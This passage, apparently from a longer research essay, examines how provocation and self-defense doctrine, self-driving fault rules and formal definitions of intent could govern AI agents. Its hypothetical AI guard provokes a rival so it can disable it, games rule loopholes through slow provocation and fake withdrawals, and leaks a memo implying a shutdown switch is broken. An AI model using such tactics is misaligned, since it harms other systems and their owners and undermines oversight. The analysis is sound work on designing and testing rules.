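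The U.S. Supreme Court case *County of Los Angeles v. Mendez* (2017) arose when two sheriff's deputies looking for a wanted parolee opened the door of a backyard shack without a search warrant and without knocking. Angel Mendez, who had been napping inside with Jennifer Garcia, got up holding a BB gun that he used on rats. The deputies fired 15 rounds and badly injured them both. The trial judge found the shooting reasonable, given what the deputies believed, but still awarded about $4 million under the "provocation rule" of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That rule made otherwise reasonable force unreasonable if an officer had intentionally or recklessly provoked the violence through a separate constitutional violation.

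The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the rule. It held that courts must judge the entry and the shooting separately, and that people in Mendez's position can generally recover damages for injuries that an unlawful entry proximately caused. It also criticized the rule for applying when the violation "created a situation which led to" the use of force, because the justices could not tell what kind of causation that meant. The same criticism would apply to an AI rule worded this way. The Court also objected that the rule depended on the officers' intent, although Fourth Amendment tests are almost always objective. In a footnote, it left open whether unreasonable police conduct before a shooting can make the shooting itself unreasonable.

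Eight years later, in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how much of an encounter judges may examine. Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes near Houston over unpaid tolls. When Barnes started to drive away, Felix jumped onto the doorsill of the moving car and fired twice, killing him. Two seconds passed between the jump and the first shot. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, considered only those two seconds, when Felix could reasonably fear for his life. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this "moment-of-threat" rule and held that the inquiry into a use of force "has no time limit".

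*Barnes* requires courts to consider earlier events as context. Those events can show how serious a threat looked, as when a driver has just led police on a five-minute chase at up to 100 miles per hour. They can also show that the officer created the threat, but the justices expressly declined to decide whether an officer's "creation of a dangerous situation" counts against the officer. The lower courts had never considered the significance of Officer Felix's decision to jump onto the car.

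If a court used the history only as context, a longer window could even help an AI guard that baits its rival. The log would show the rival's repeated attacks, which would make the latest one look more dangerous.

Lower courts had already split on officer-created danger, as Higginbotham (2025) describes in *Barnes v. Felix*, the Fifth Circuit's decision on remand. The Sixth Circuit had said that deadly force may be excessive when officers unreasonably put themselves in harm's way, while the Fourth Circuit had called an officer's role in creating the danger irrelevant.

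The decision again went in Felix's favor. In 2024 the same judge had written that he would have found the shooting unreasonable if he could have considered the whole encounter. Once he could, he found both the shooting and the jump onto the doorsill reasonable, so he didn't have to decide what would follow if the jump had been unreasonable. A *Harvard Law Review* comment, *Barnes v. Felix*, notes that the Supreme Court's majority gave no further guidance on which factors to weigh. It warns lower courts not to follow a concurrence by four justices that, in the comment's view, mistakes Barnes's disobedience for flight. Higginbotham cites that concurrence repeatedly. Barnes's mother has since asked the Supreme Court to hear the case again (Fomby and Fomby, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*).

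Two other appeals courts reconsidered shootings after *Barnes*, and neither changed the result. The Eighth Circuit had let a lawsuit go ahead against an officer who fired a launcher. Minnesota Lawyer (2026) reports that the court reached the same result and said it had never applied the moment-of-threat rule in that case. In the Fourth Circuit's *Margaret Byers v. Gordon Painter* (2026), the trial court had wrongly considered only the last moments before a shooting. The appeals court considered all the circumstances and still denied the officer immunity. Three cases are too few to show a trend, but they suggest that considering a longer period matters less than how courts treat the events within it.

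### What an AI version has to specify

The Supreme Court wrote in *Barnes* that these cases have no "on/off switch". A designer who wants an initial-aggressor rule for an AI has to build such a switch, and the guard example shows where that is difficult.

The designer would start by listing the first moves that make an agent lose its defensive exception. If the list contains only intrusions into other agents' processes, the guard can provoke the rival without making a listed move. It takes a slot that is open to anyone, the rival attacks, and the rule marks the rival as the aggressor. Provocation is still worth 47 and neutrality 4, so the rule hasn't reduced the guard's incentive to provoke.

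Adding slot-taking to the list changes the result. If the guard then has no way to regain its right of defense, it must endure any attack it provokes, and the expected value of provocation is 0.60 × (−50) − 1 = −31. But the guard also loses its defense whenever it takes a slot for ordinary work. The list also needs exceptions. An administrator who shuts down one of the guard's processes is like an officer making a valid arrest, and the guard should never treat the shutdown as a first use of force.

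Robinson's bus passenger example makes this harder. If a grossly disproportionate reply restores the defense, the guard can regain its exception by making a small first move against a hot-tempered rival. Taking a slot is a minor annoyance, the guard loses 50 if it doesn't answer an attack, and only force will stop the attack. Provocation is then worth 47 again. The clause that protects the man at the bus stop also protects the guard, and the order and severity of their moves don't distinguish them. American law distinguishes them by whether the aggressor wanted the attack, which a later section discusses.

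Designers could leave that clause out. It would be cruel to tell a person to accept being shot because of a push, but a program can often be restored from a backup. However, the company that owns the servers the guard protects would bear the loss.

Even a good list is useless if nobody can tell which agent moved first. The clocks on two machines can disagree by more than the time between two moves, and either agent might alter its own log. The order of events should come from a record that neither agent controls.

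Next comes the length of the window. Suppose that slot-taking is on the list, that there is no way back, and that a first move stops counting after a fixed time. Let q be the share of provoked attacks that arrive after the window has closed. Provocation is then worth

0.60 × [80q − 50(1 − q)] − 1 = 78q − 31

This exceeds the 4 from neutrality when q is above about 0.45, so a window that catches 60% of provoked attacks is long enough if the guard can't influence the delay. If the guard can find a provocation that works slowly, like Bertha's letter, q approaches 1 and provocation is worth 47 again.

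If the window is very long, one careless move would leave the guard unable to respond for months, and any rival that knew this could attack it safely. No single length solves both problems, so a designer might give each kind of first move its own window, based on how long its effects usually last.

Finally, the rule must specify what counts as withdrawal. Suppose the guard can regain its exception by sending a notice, and the rival is a simple script that doesn't read messages. The guard takes the slot, waits for the attack, sends the notice and, when the attack continues, disables the rival. Sending the notice doesn't reduce the guard's payoff, so provocation is worth 47 again, and a guard trying to provoke an attack would do better to target a rival that can't read messages. At a minimum, the notice should count only if it reaches a program or person able to call off the attack, and only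 after they have had time to do so.

Penalizing withdrawal would also help, but the penalty would have to be large. If the guard incurs a penalty w whenever it withdraws under attack, provocation remains the better choice until 0.60 × (80 − w) − 1 falls below 4, which requires w to exceed about 72.

A simpler option is to make the guard give up what the fight is about. After a withdrawal, it could still use force to stop a continuing attack, but a scheduler outside its control would keep it off the machines the rival leaves behind. If those machines account for the whole gain of 100, an attack met with force leaves the guard with −20, and provocation is worth 0.60 × (−20) − 1 = −13. The guard would still defend itself, because −20 is better than −50, but it would no longer gain from provoking the attack. An aggressor that sincerely wants to stop fighting should be willing to accept that condition.

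The rival can also fake a withdrawal. It could attack, send a withdrawal notice as soon as the guard responds, and attack again once the guard stops. The guard should therefore stop only when it can verify that the rival has given up its access to the guard's systems, and neither side should get more than one reset per window.

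## A first-fault rule in mathematics: self-driving cars

Engineers of self-driving cars have already written a rule for assigning fault by the order of moves. No car can stop others from running into it, so a safety standard has to separate the crashes a car causes from those it couldn't prevent. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such a rule, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology.

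They started from the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their acts could harm others. For driving, they broke this duty into five common-sense rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where you can't see well, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another. RSS turns these rules into inequalities that a computer can check continuously.

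### Safe distance and proper response

In the simplest case, one car follows another in a single lane. The distance between them is safe if the rear car can avoid a collision even when the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows for. The calculation assumes that the rear car speeds up at its maximum rate until it reacts, then brakes moderately until it stops. The safe distance is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

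or zero if that comes out negative. Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's maximum acceleration, b is the minimum braking required of the rear car, and B is the maximum braking allowed to the front car. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping.

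Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m and speeds up to 21.5 m/s before it reacts, then covers another 57.8 m while braking. The front car stops in 25 m. The safe distance is therefore 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 m.

The distance depends heavily on the values chosen. In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) quotes an example with a response time of 0.3 s and a maximum acceleration of 2 m/s², which would reduce the distance to 34 m. If the front car could stop dead, the distance would be 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values, since they determine what drivers may assume about each other.

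A situation is *dangerous* when two cars are closer than the safe distance. On a road with several lanes, it is dangerous only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The *proper response* depends on which distance became unsafe last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. The front car may do anything except brake harder than B. After a collision, any car that failed to respond properly is *responsible*, so both cars can be.

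RSS also settles how far back to look, a question courts have found very hard when applying first-aggressor rules. The inquiry starts when the situation last became dangerous. Anything earlier is irrelevant, because proper responses from that moment on would still have prevented the collision.

### Why no collision occurs if everyone complies

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that if every car responds properly, there are no collisions. In the proof for a single lane, the cars start at a safe distance and can't collide without first passing through a dangerous one. When the distance first becomes dangerous, the rear car still has just enough room for the proper response, so it either gets back to a safe distance or stops without touching the front car. If it stops, it waits until the distance is safe, and the argument starts again.

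The proof handles many cars in pairs. Each proper response limits how a car may accelerate, and a car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the strictest. This could fail if a front car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, because it might then have to accelerate and brake at the same time.

The result assumes that cars measure positions and speeds correctly, that nobody exceeds the limits on braking and acceleration, and that everyone follows the rules. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023), which extends the proofs to intersections, warns that the last assumption may be false.

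Under RSS, when another car breaks the rules, a car must take evasive action if it can do so without violating its duties to other cars. Even a driver with a green light must brake for a car stuck in the intersection if there is enough room. This resembles a duty to retreat, and RSS has no defensive exception that would let a car ram another whose driver is at fault.

Hidden vehicles make it harder to assign responsibility. Suppose a yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance, and the red car blocks its view of a blue car that has stopped ahead. The red car swerves at the last moment. The yellow car can't swerve because there is traffic beside it, so it hits the blue car. Under RSS, the yellow car isn't responsible, because it may assume that the red car is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Normal highway driving would be impossible without that assumption. The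 red car did break the rules, but it wasn't in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can blame it. The theorem still holds, since the crash couldn't have happened unless someone broke the rules.

### Later proofs and standards

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, used a theorem prover to check the result that compliant cars do not collide, for two cars driving in the same direction in one lane. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, posed the separate challenge problem of determining whether every collision has a responsible party.

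Real cars see each other with a slight delay, so two cars may disagree about when the danger began. Roohi and colleagues were not sure that such a moment always exists. They also argued informally that cars computing the safe distance from delayed readings could follow the rules and still crash. None of the automatic verification tools they surveyed could express the problem. Writing the rules out formally exposed other oddities. For example, they noted that the original rules, read literally, would never let a rear car move forward again once it had stopped in a dangerous situation.

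Hasuo described the RSS principles as "contracts" between road users that could settle who is liable for a crash, and singled out IEEE 2846 among the efforts to use RSS in standards. That standard, published by the engineering body IEEE in 2022, covers the assumptions that safety models make about other road users, such as how hard they may brake. It standardizes the inputs to a model like RSS and doesn't decide who is at fault. Researchers still use RSS. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) calls it a well-known approach and builds on it.

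### Cutting in and braking for no reason

RSS handles reckless cut-ins well. Suppose two cars are traveling at 20 m/s in neighboring lanes, one 20 m ahead, and the leading car moves into the other's lane. The lengthwise distance was already below the safe minimum of 43 m, but that didn't matter while the cars were in separate lanes. The danger begins when the sideways distance becomes unsafe, so the proper response is to stop moving sideways, which only the car changing lanes has to do. If it carries on and the cars collide, it is responsible. The other car is also responsible if it could have avoided the collision and didn't.

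If the leading car had moved over while 60 m ahead and then slowed down, the lengthwise distance would have become unsafe last, and the rear car would have had the duty to respond. The order of events determines responsibility, as in the bar fight where Ray punches first.

A staged insurance crash is more like the fight that Ray provokes with a joke. A driver brakes hard without needing to so that the car behind runs into them, then claims compensation. Suppose the cars are 30 m apart and both travelling at 20 m/s. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 25 m. The follower holds its speed for half a second, then brakes at 4 m/s². It needs 60 m to stop but has only 55 m, so it hits the front car at about 6 m/s.

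Under RSS, the follower alone is responsible, because it was 13 m too close and should already have been braking. The front car stayed within the braking limit of 8 m/s², and its reason for braking is irrelevant under the rule. Hasuo lists awareness of intentions and knowledge as future work for RSS, with turn signals as the example.

RSS protects careful drivers. A follower who kept 43 m away and responded properly would have stopped in time, so a fraudster needs a victim who is already breaking the rule. Such victims are easy to find, since a 30 m gap at this speed is 1.5 seconds and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues themselves observe that highway drivers often leave much less.

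An obvious repair would be to forbid hard braking unless something requires it. A computer could check whether the surrounding cars, pedestrians or traffic lights required the front car to brake hard, and flag the stop if none did. The ban wouldn't conflict with other duties, because it would lapse whenever another rule required braking. But it would penalize a driver who stopped for a plastic bag that looked like an animal, and it might lead cautious cars to hesitate before braking.

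Two fraudsters could also get around the ban by working together. One cuts in sharply in front of the other, who then has a genuine reason to brake, and the victim behind hits the second car. Like the red car that swerved, the first car broke the rules but was not in the collision.

### Dividing the responsibility

*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed measuring each agent's share of responsibility for a crash, its "degree of responsibility", by replaying a recording of the crash. For each moment in the recording, the method gives one group of agents the safest available actions, leaves the other agents' actions unchanged, and has everyone act as safely as possible from the next moment on. It then computes how likely the crash still is, and repeats this for every possible group. To calculate the shares, which add up to 1, it uses the Shapley value, a formula from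 game theory for dividing a joint result. The formula averages how much each agent's safer conduct reduces the likelihood of the crash over all the orders in which agents could join the group.

Niu and colleagues tried this on three simulated crashes. A car that hit a pedestrian got a share of 1, and a car driving beside it got 0. When a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle, each got 0.5, since either could have prevented the crash by stopping. A car that left a gas station and merged into a truck got 1.

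They didn't test a staged crash, but a simplified one can be worked out by hand. Suppose the crash depends only on one moment, when the front car stops and the follower drives on. If either had acted differently, there would have been no crash, so each gets a share of 0.5. Now suppose the front car stopped for a child. Driving on would have hit the child, which also counts as a crash, so the front car's share falls to 0 and the follower's rises to 1. The measure can therefore distinguish needless braking from necessary braking, which RSS can't, but it treats a fraudster the same as a nervous driver who brakes at a shadow.

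The measure also treats tailgating strangely. If the front car stops needlessly and the follower was so close that even immediate braking would have been too late, the front car gets all the responsibility. The follower isn't faulted for having come too close, because the method assumes that the front car would have behaved safely afterwards.

The same assumption clears the guard of blame. To assess the guard's decision to take the contested slot, the method assumes that everyone acts as safely as possible afterwards, which for the rival means not attacking. Taking the slot then makes no difference, so the guard's share of the blame is 0 and the rival's is 1. The needless stop received a share because the collision depended only on physics after it. Provocation works through another agent's later choice, which the method always assumes will be safe. The method could use the rival's real tendencies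 instead, but someone would have to estimate them.

Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, learned the shares of responsibility from recorded driving in Boston. Their model generally gave more responsibility to the car behind. In 120 simulated scenarios, a controller using the learned shares had a safety-violation rate of 0.83%, compared with 2.5% for one that split responsibility evenly. A controller that assumed worst-case behavior from everyone had the same 0.83% rate but spent more time off the road. Learning the customary shares seems to work for driving, but using them to judge a staged crash would mostly reproduce the presumption against the following driver that the fraudster relies on.

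Some methods for testing self-driving cars ignore the provoker's conduct. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) generates maneuvers that lead the tested car into collisions. It then replays each maneuver with a reference driver, based mainly on a UN regulation, in place of the tested car's software. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the software is at fault. This is a sensible way to find software defects, but a court that used it would never consider the conduct of a fraudster who provoked the crash.

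*Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) instead measures how much one agent reduces another's options. It objects that RSS can hold a car responsible for departing from the proper response even when the departure helped other road users. Its measure would presumably register a needless stop, because the stop leaves the car behind with few options. Taking a processor slot from a rival might barely register, because the rival could still do almost anything else.

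### What a general agent lacks

Fault can be computed on the road largely because danger there can be measured physically. Sensors measure distance and speed, and a formula uses them to calculate whether the cars can still avoid each other. The guard would need a similar measure of how close the rival is to attacking, but that depends on the rival's code and goals, which the guard may not be able to inspect.

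Physics also limits what other drivers can do, so regulators can choose a plausible maximum for braking and base the worst case on it. Nothing comparable limits how an agent might react to losing a slot. If the guard had to allow for every possible reaction, it could hardly act at all, like a driver who treats every car ahead as if it were standing still.

Cars also have a standard safe response, which is to brake. Braking works against many dangers and doesn't cause a new collision if the cars behind keep their distance. But the guard's only effective response to an attack is to disable the rival permanently.

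Finally, traffic law settles in advance who is behind whom and who has priority. On the guard's network, the slots are open to anyone, so neither program has to yield. Rules of priority are the easiest condition to supply, since the network's owner could introduce a queue, reservations or a minimum wait between claims. A scheduler could then detect any program that took a slot out of turn. But a guard that always waited its turn, and claimed only the slots whose loss would most provoke the rival, would be like the driver who brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason.

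## Provoking in order to respond: testing cause and intent

A driver who brakes needlessly and a guard that claims slots to annoy its rival can both comply with a rule about first moves, because their conduct is wrong due to their reasons for it. American criminal law has a separate rule for people who intentionally provoke others, which addresses those reasons and applies whether or not the provoker struck first.

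The Model Penal Code's version, as reproduced by Open Casebook, bars only deadly force and requires a purpose to cause death or serious injury, but the clause doesn't define "provoked". The Connecticut Judicial Branch's model jury instruction, *Exceptions to Justification*, is more explicit. The state must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the defendant specifically intended to provoke the other person's force and intended to injure or kill that person. Proof that the defendant's conduct "elicited" the force is not enough. If the state proves both intents, the defendant loses the right to use any force, not just deadly force. Under the commentary, the provocation can also be an attack on a third party. For example, Ray would lose his defense if he shoved Tom's friend to make Tom swing at him, intending to hurt Tom in response.

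Other states have different intent requirements. The Oregon Legislature's *Defense—Use of Physical Force in Defense of Person—Provocation* (2009) is a one-sentence instruction that mentions only the intent to injure. In 1985, Robinson found that Montana required only that the defendant purposely or knowingly provoked the force, not that he planned to injure anyone. Kentucky and Wisconsin required an intent to cause death or serious injury. Robinson objected that this stricter requirement protects someone who provokes a fight to inflict a minor injury, because he escapes liability for exactly the offense he planned.

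Connecticut's wording separates two questions that a rule for an AI would also have to address: whether the provoking act caused the attack, and whether the agent acted in order to be attacked so that it could do harm in return.

### Measuring the cause

The simplest measure of cause is how much the provoking act raises the chance of an attack:

P(attack | do(provoke)) − P(attack | do(neutral))

The "do" means that someone sets the guard's action instead of observing what it chose. This matters because if the guard mostly takes the contested slot at busy hours, when the rival is more aggressive anyway, the logs will show many attacks after slot-taking even if slot-taking has no effect.

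For the guard, the measure is 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) bases an agent's "degree of blameworthiness" for an outcome on the same difference. The score falls if the better alternative would have demanded more of the agent. Hardly anyone would blame Bob, for example, for not giving up his own life to save Tom. The guard's score remains 0.55 because neutrality requires less of it than provocation does.

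The result depends on the baseline. A guard that has taken the slot every day for a year might describe slot-taking as its normal conduct, and its next provocation would score zero against that baseline. The designers therefore have to set the neutral action in advance.

The measure is also of little use for judging whether provocation caused any single attack. In 100 episodes with provocation, the rival attacks about 60 times, and at most about five of those attacks would have happened anyway. So provocation made the difference in at least 92% of the attacks, but we can't tell from the figures which ones.

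The measure is sometimes plainly wrong about a single case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe Suzy, who shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy stands ready to throw his own if she doesn't. Suzy broke the bottle, even though it would have broken anyway. Similarly, suppose a second program takes the contested slot whenever the guard leaves it free. The rival then attacks 60% of the time whatever the guard does, so the difference is zero, even when the guard took the slot and set off the attack.

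Definitions of *actual causation* deal with such cases. The one that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl has three conditions:

- The act and the outcome both happened.
- If the act had been different, and some chosen set of other facts had stayed as they actually were, the outcome would not have happened.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. If dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, "dropping the cigarette and sneezing" did not.

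In the slot case, we hold fixed the fact that the second program didn't take the slot. If the guard hadn't taken it either, nobody would have, and a rival that attacked only because the slot was taken would not have attacked. The guard's taking the slot was therefore an actual cause of the attack.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, discusses two snipers whose bullets pierce a victim's heart at the same moment. Neither could have prevented the death, but both are responsible. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, the two shots together are the cause and each shot is part of it. Beckers prefers definitions that count a condition as a cause if it is needed to make some set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Either shot was enough to kill, so under these definitions each is a cause. Beckers also rejects defining causation as a rise in probability, arguing that this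 can't give sensible results.

These definitions require a model of the particular episode, including what would have made the rival attack and what the second program was waiting for. An investigator can build one if both are simple scripts that the investigator can read. The definitions are less useful to a guard deciding at t1, when the rival's reaction is still unknown. The guard could use the difference in probability to choose its action, and an investigator could use actual causation afterwards.

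### Provoking by changing beliefs

Taking a slot changes something on the network, whereas Bertha's hoax letter made Ben draw a gun by changing only what he believed. *Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (Kato, 2026) extends a standard model of conflicts to cover acts like the letter. The standard model consists of situations, the moves that each party can make between them, and each party's preferences. Any act that leaves the situation unchanged counts as doing nothing. Kato adds announcements, military exercises, leaks and bluffs, which leave the situation unchanged but give other parties new evidence about each party's possible moves and preferences.

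Kato defines an act as enabling provocation if it meets two conditions. First, the other party previously judged that it had no good reason to move and now judges that it has one. Second, the provoker would welcome at least one of the moves that now look attractive to the other party.

Suppose the rival holds back because it believes the network's administrator would shut it down if it attacked. The guard then lets it find a memo suggesting that the shutdown switch is broken. One of Kato's examples has this structure, and the outcome depends on how the rival handles conflicting evidence. The memo removes the deterrent if doubts about the switch are enough for the rival to ignore the switch, but has no effect if any evidence that the switch works is enough to deter the rival.

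A list of forbidden first moves on the network wouldn't cover leaking the memo, but the difference in probability would catch it if the designers count the leak as a possible provoking act. Kato's definition doesn't involve probabilities or assume that the other party will attack, so it identifies acts worth measuring without showing how dangerous they are. Its second condition also depends on the guard's incentives. The guard welcomes an attack because it gains 80 from one. Under a flat ban on force, it would lose 50 from an attack, so nothing it did would meet the definition.

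### The neighbor and the house paint

Even a good measure of cause isn't enough to decide who forfeits self-defense. In Robinson's example, a neighbor is enraged by a house's new color. Suppose the neighbor had a 90% chance of attacking over the paint and would otherwise never have attacked. The owner's choice of paint then scores 0.90, well above the guard's 0.55, and is an actual cause of the attack under any of the definitions above. If causing an attack were enough to forfeit self-defense, the owner would have a weaker claim to it than the guard.

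Robinson objects that someone who blamelessly causes an attack is no more to blame than someone who had nothing to do with it. The law sometimes holds people liable without fault to discourage very dangerous activities, but that reasoning doesn't apply here, because almost anything might provoke somebody. Robinson also points to an oddity in Texas law, under which an insult did not entitle anyone to use force, but a person who provoked an attack with an insult could not resist that unlawful force.

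Another problem for AI agents is that if causing an attack were enough to lose the defensive exception, a rival could disarm the guard by attacking whenever the guard did some routine task. The guard would then have to give up either the task or its defense.

An "at fault" requirement is too vague to solve this. In another of Robinson's examples, a camper's defective muffler starts a forest fire, and he burns a field as a firebreak to save a town. He might be at fault for the muffler, for the risk of a spark, for the risk to the town, or for making it necessary to burn the field. The guard's conduct involves a similar chain of events. The guard takes the slot deliberately in every case, including during ordinary work, so a useful test has to examine its intent regarding the attack and the injury to the rival that follow.

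### Defining what an agent intends

Most formal definitions of intention in this area start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would stop acting were that outcome certain anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants so that they will grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop watering them.

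In that earlier definition, an agent that does *a* intends to affect a set of outcomes *O* if

E[u(*a*)] ≤ max E[u(*a′*, with *O* as it would be under *a*)]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy the inequality. The outcomes the agent cares about may form part of a larger set that does. The left side is the expected utility of what the agent did. On the right, the agent does something else, *a′*, but the outcomes in *O* turn out as if it had done *a*. The maximum is over a "reference set" of alternatives. If the right side is at least as large, the agent had no reason to do *a* once those outcomes were secure.

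The guard meets this test. Provoking the rival is worth 47 to the guard, after subtracting 1 for the provocation itself. If the guard stayed neutral and the rival still attacked 60% of the time, the guard would get 0.60 × 80 = 48. The guard would therefore do better by staying neutral if the attacks happened anyway, so it intends to affect whether the rival attacks.

The same calculation works for the injury. Suppose the guard stays neutral and something disables the rival in 60% of episodes, while attacks remain at 5%. The guard then gets 60 − 1 = 59, so it also intends to affect whether the rival is disabled. It would do even better if the rival were disabled without any attack, but it needs the attack to disable the rival. The damage to its own servers, by contrast, is a side effect. If the guard stayed neutral but its servers suffered as much damage as they do under provocation, it would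 get 5 − 12 = −7, far below 47.

This helps with the Model Penal Code's puzzle about conditional purposes. Many guards intend to disable a rival if it attacks. A guard that would have left the slot alone if the attack had been coming anyway is also trying to bring about the attack.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's first definition covers intending to affect a variable, such as whether a patient survives. A surgeon who intends to affect this may intend survival and not death, so they added a definition of intending a particular outcome. As Ward and colleagues summarize it, the agent must intend to affect the variable, and the outcome must be possible and the best available under the agent's choice.

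Ward and colleagues found that this addition counts some unintended outcomes as intended and misses some intended ones. In their example, a recommendation program gets a reward when a user keeps watching, and it can show addictive videos to make that happen. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the program a larger reward, although the program can't cause this. Under the 2018 definition, the program intends the user to "watch" while asleep, because that is the best outcome, and doesn't intend the watching that its videos produce.

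Their correction is to secure the outcome only in particular *settings*, meaning particular combinations of the facts outside the agent's control. An agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes *Y* in the settings *W* if, for some alternative policy π′,

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with *Y* as under π in the settings *W*]

and neither *Y* nor *W* contains anything superfluous. Suppose the rival is in one of three moods. In 5% of episodes it attacks regardless, in 55% it attacks only if provoked, and in 40% it never attacks. Securing the attack in the 55% brings a neutral guard from 4 up to 48, which is enough. Securing it in the 5% as well adds nothing. The guard therefore intentionally causes the attack only when the rival would otherwise have stayed quiet.

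Ward and colleagues proved that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. The agent's model can be wrong, so a rule would need a separate check of what really caused the attack.

### Experiments on GPT-4

An agent's utility function is often unknown, so Ward and colleagues also gave a version based on behavior. An observer guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent then acts differently. The researchers tried this in a few conversations with GPT-4, a language model now several generations old.

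In one example, a user who seemed to be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user said an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioral definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user medical help.

In another, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit. It stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana and kept hinting if the user mentioned an apple. When the researchers told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the user toward "monkey". A manufactured threat has the same structure, in that an agent brings about one event because it makes the next one possible. However, the researchers had told GPT-4 about the link and asked it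 to reason its way to the goal.

A third conversation exposed a weakness of the method. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text so that the user would know how to make C-4. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. The added sentence was supposed to guarantee an outcome, but it also gave the model new information.

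These were demonstrations with single prompts, so they show how to apply the definition but not how reliably it works.

### Taking the permission away

Guaranteeing an attack in advance is awkward on a real network because someone would have to attack the guard. A simpler test is to remove the guard's option to use defensive force at t2 and see whether its choice at t1 changes.

Provoking without using force is worth −31 to the original guard, the same as when it permanently lost the defense by taking the slot. Neutrality is worth 0.05 × (−50) = −2.5, so the guard switches to neutrality. The switch shows that the permission to use force was its reason for provoking.

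Suppose a second guard uses the contested slot to run a backup, which gives it an independent benefit of 60. Everything else is the same.

| | With defensive force | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard takes the slot | 47 | −31 |
| Backup guard takes the slot | 107 | 29 |
| Either guard stays neutral | 4 | −2.5 |

The backup guard takes the slot either way, so under this test it knew of the risk but did not intend it. The same would be true of Ray if he had told his joke because he found it funny. Any independent benefit above 28.5 would produce the same result.

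That verdict may be too lenient. The backup guard gains 103 by taking the slot instead of staying neutral, and 43 of that comes from the extra attacks. The formal definitions give a different result. If the guard stayed neutral, it would get 48 with only the attack secured and 64 with only the backup secured, both less than the 107 it gets by taking the slot. With both secured it would get 108, so by these definitions it intends both the attack and the backup.

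Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allowed for larger sets of outcomes because of cases like this. In their example, Louis wants Rufus and Sibella dead, so he plants a bomb at the table where they will have lunch. He would still plant it if either death were already guaranteed, so a test that treated one death at a time as guaranteed would find that he intended neither. The option-removal test fails in the same way when motives are mixed. The Connecticut instruction doesn't require the intent to provoke to be the only intent, so an agent with two reasons shouldn't escape the rule just because the innocent one would have been enough.

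We can expose the second motive by offering the guard another way to get the benefit. Suppose the backup guard could run its backup on a different machine, also with a penalty of 1, without annoying the rival. If defensive force is permitted, the other machine is worth 63 and the contested slot 107, so the guard still prefers the contested slot. If defensive force is not permitted, the other machine is worth 56.5 and the contested slot 29, so the guard moves its backup, which shows that it chose the provocative route because of the permission.

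Under the formal definitions, intent also depends on which alternatives are in the reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner give the example of a man who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both results if the alternative is having no job, but only intends to impress her if the alternative is another job with the same pay. Testers should therefore give the guard a harmless way to get every ordinary benefit that the provoking act could bring.

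### Purpose, recklessness or negligence

If the lenient verdict is right, the backup guard lacks the purpose that the Model Penal Code's rule on provokers requires. It also does not "knowingly" cause the attack, as UMKC School of Law's text of the code defines the term, because a 60% chance is not practical certainty. At most it is reckless, so it would keep its defense.

Ferzan argues that requiring purpose is too narrow. Suppose Andrew wants his friend's attention and blasts a horn beside a dog he knows hates loud noises. He isn't trying to get bitten, but he can hardly complain if the dog bites him. Ferzan thinks the same reasoning applies to people, except that a person who attacks still acts wrongly. Ferzan holds that provocateurs forfeit their defense when they "subjectively appreciate that they are running the risk" of an attack and have no justification or excuse for running it.

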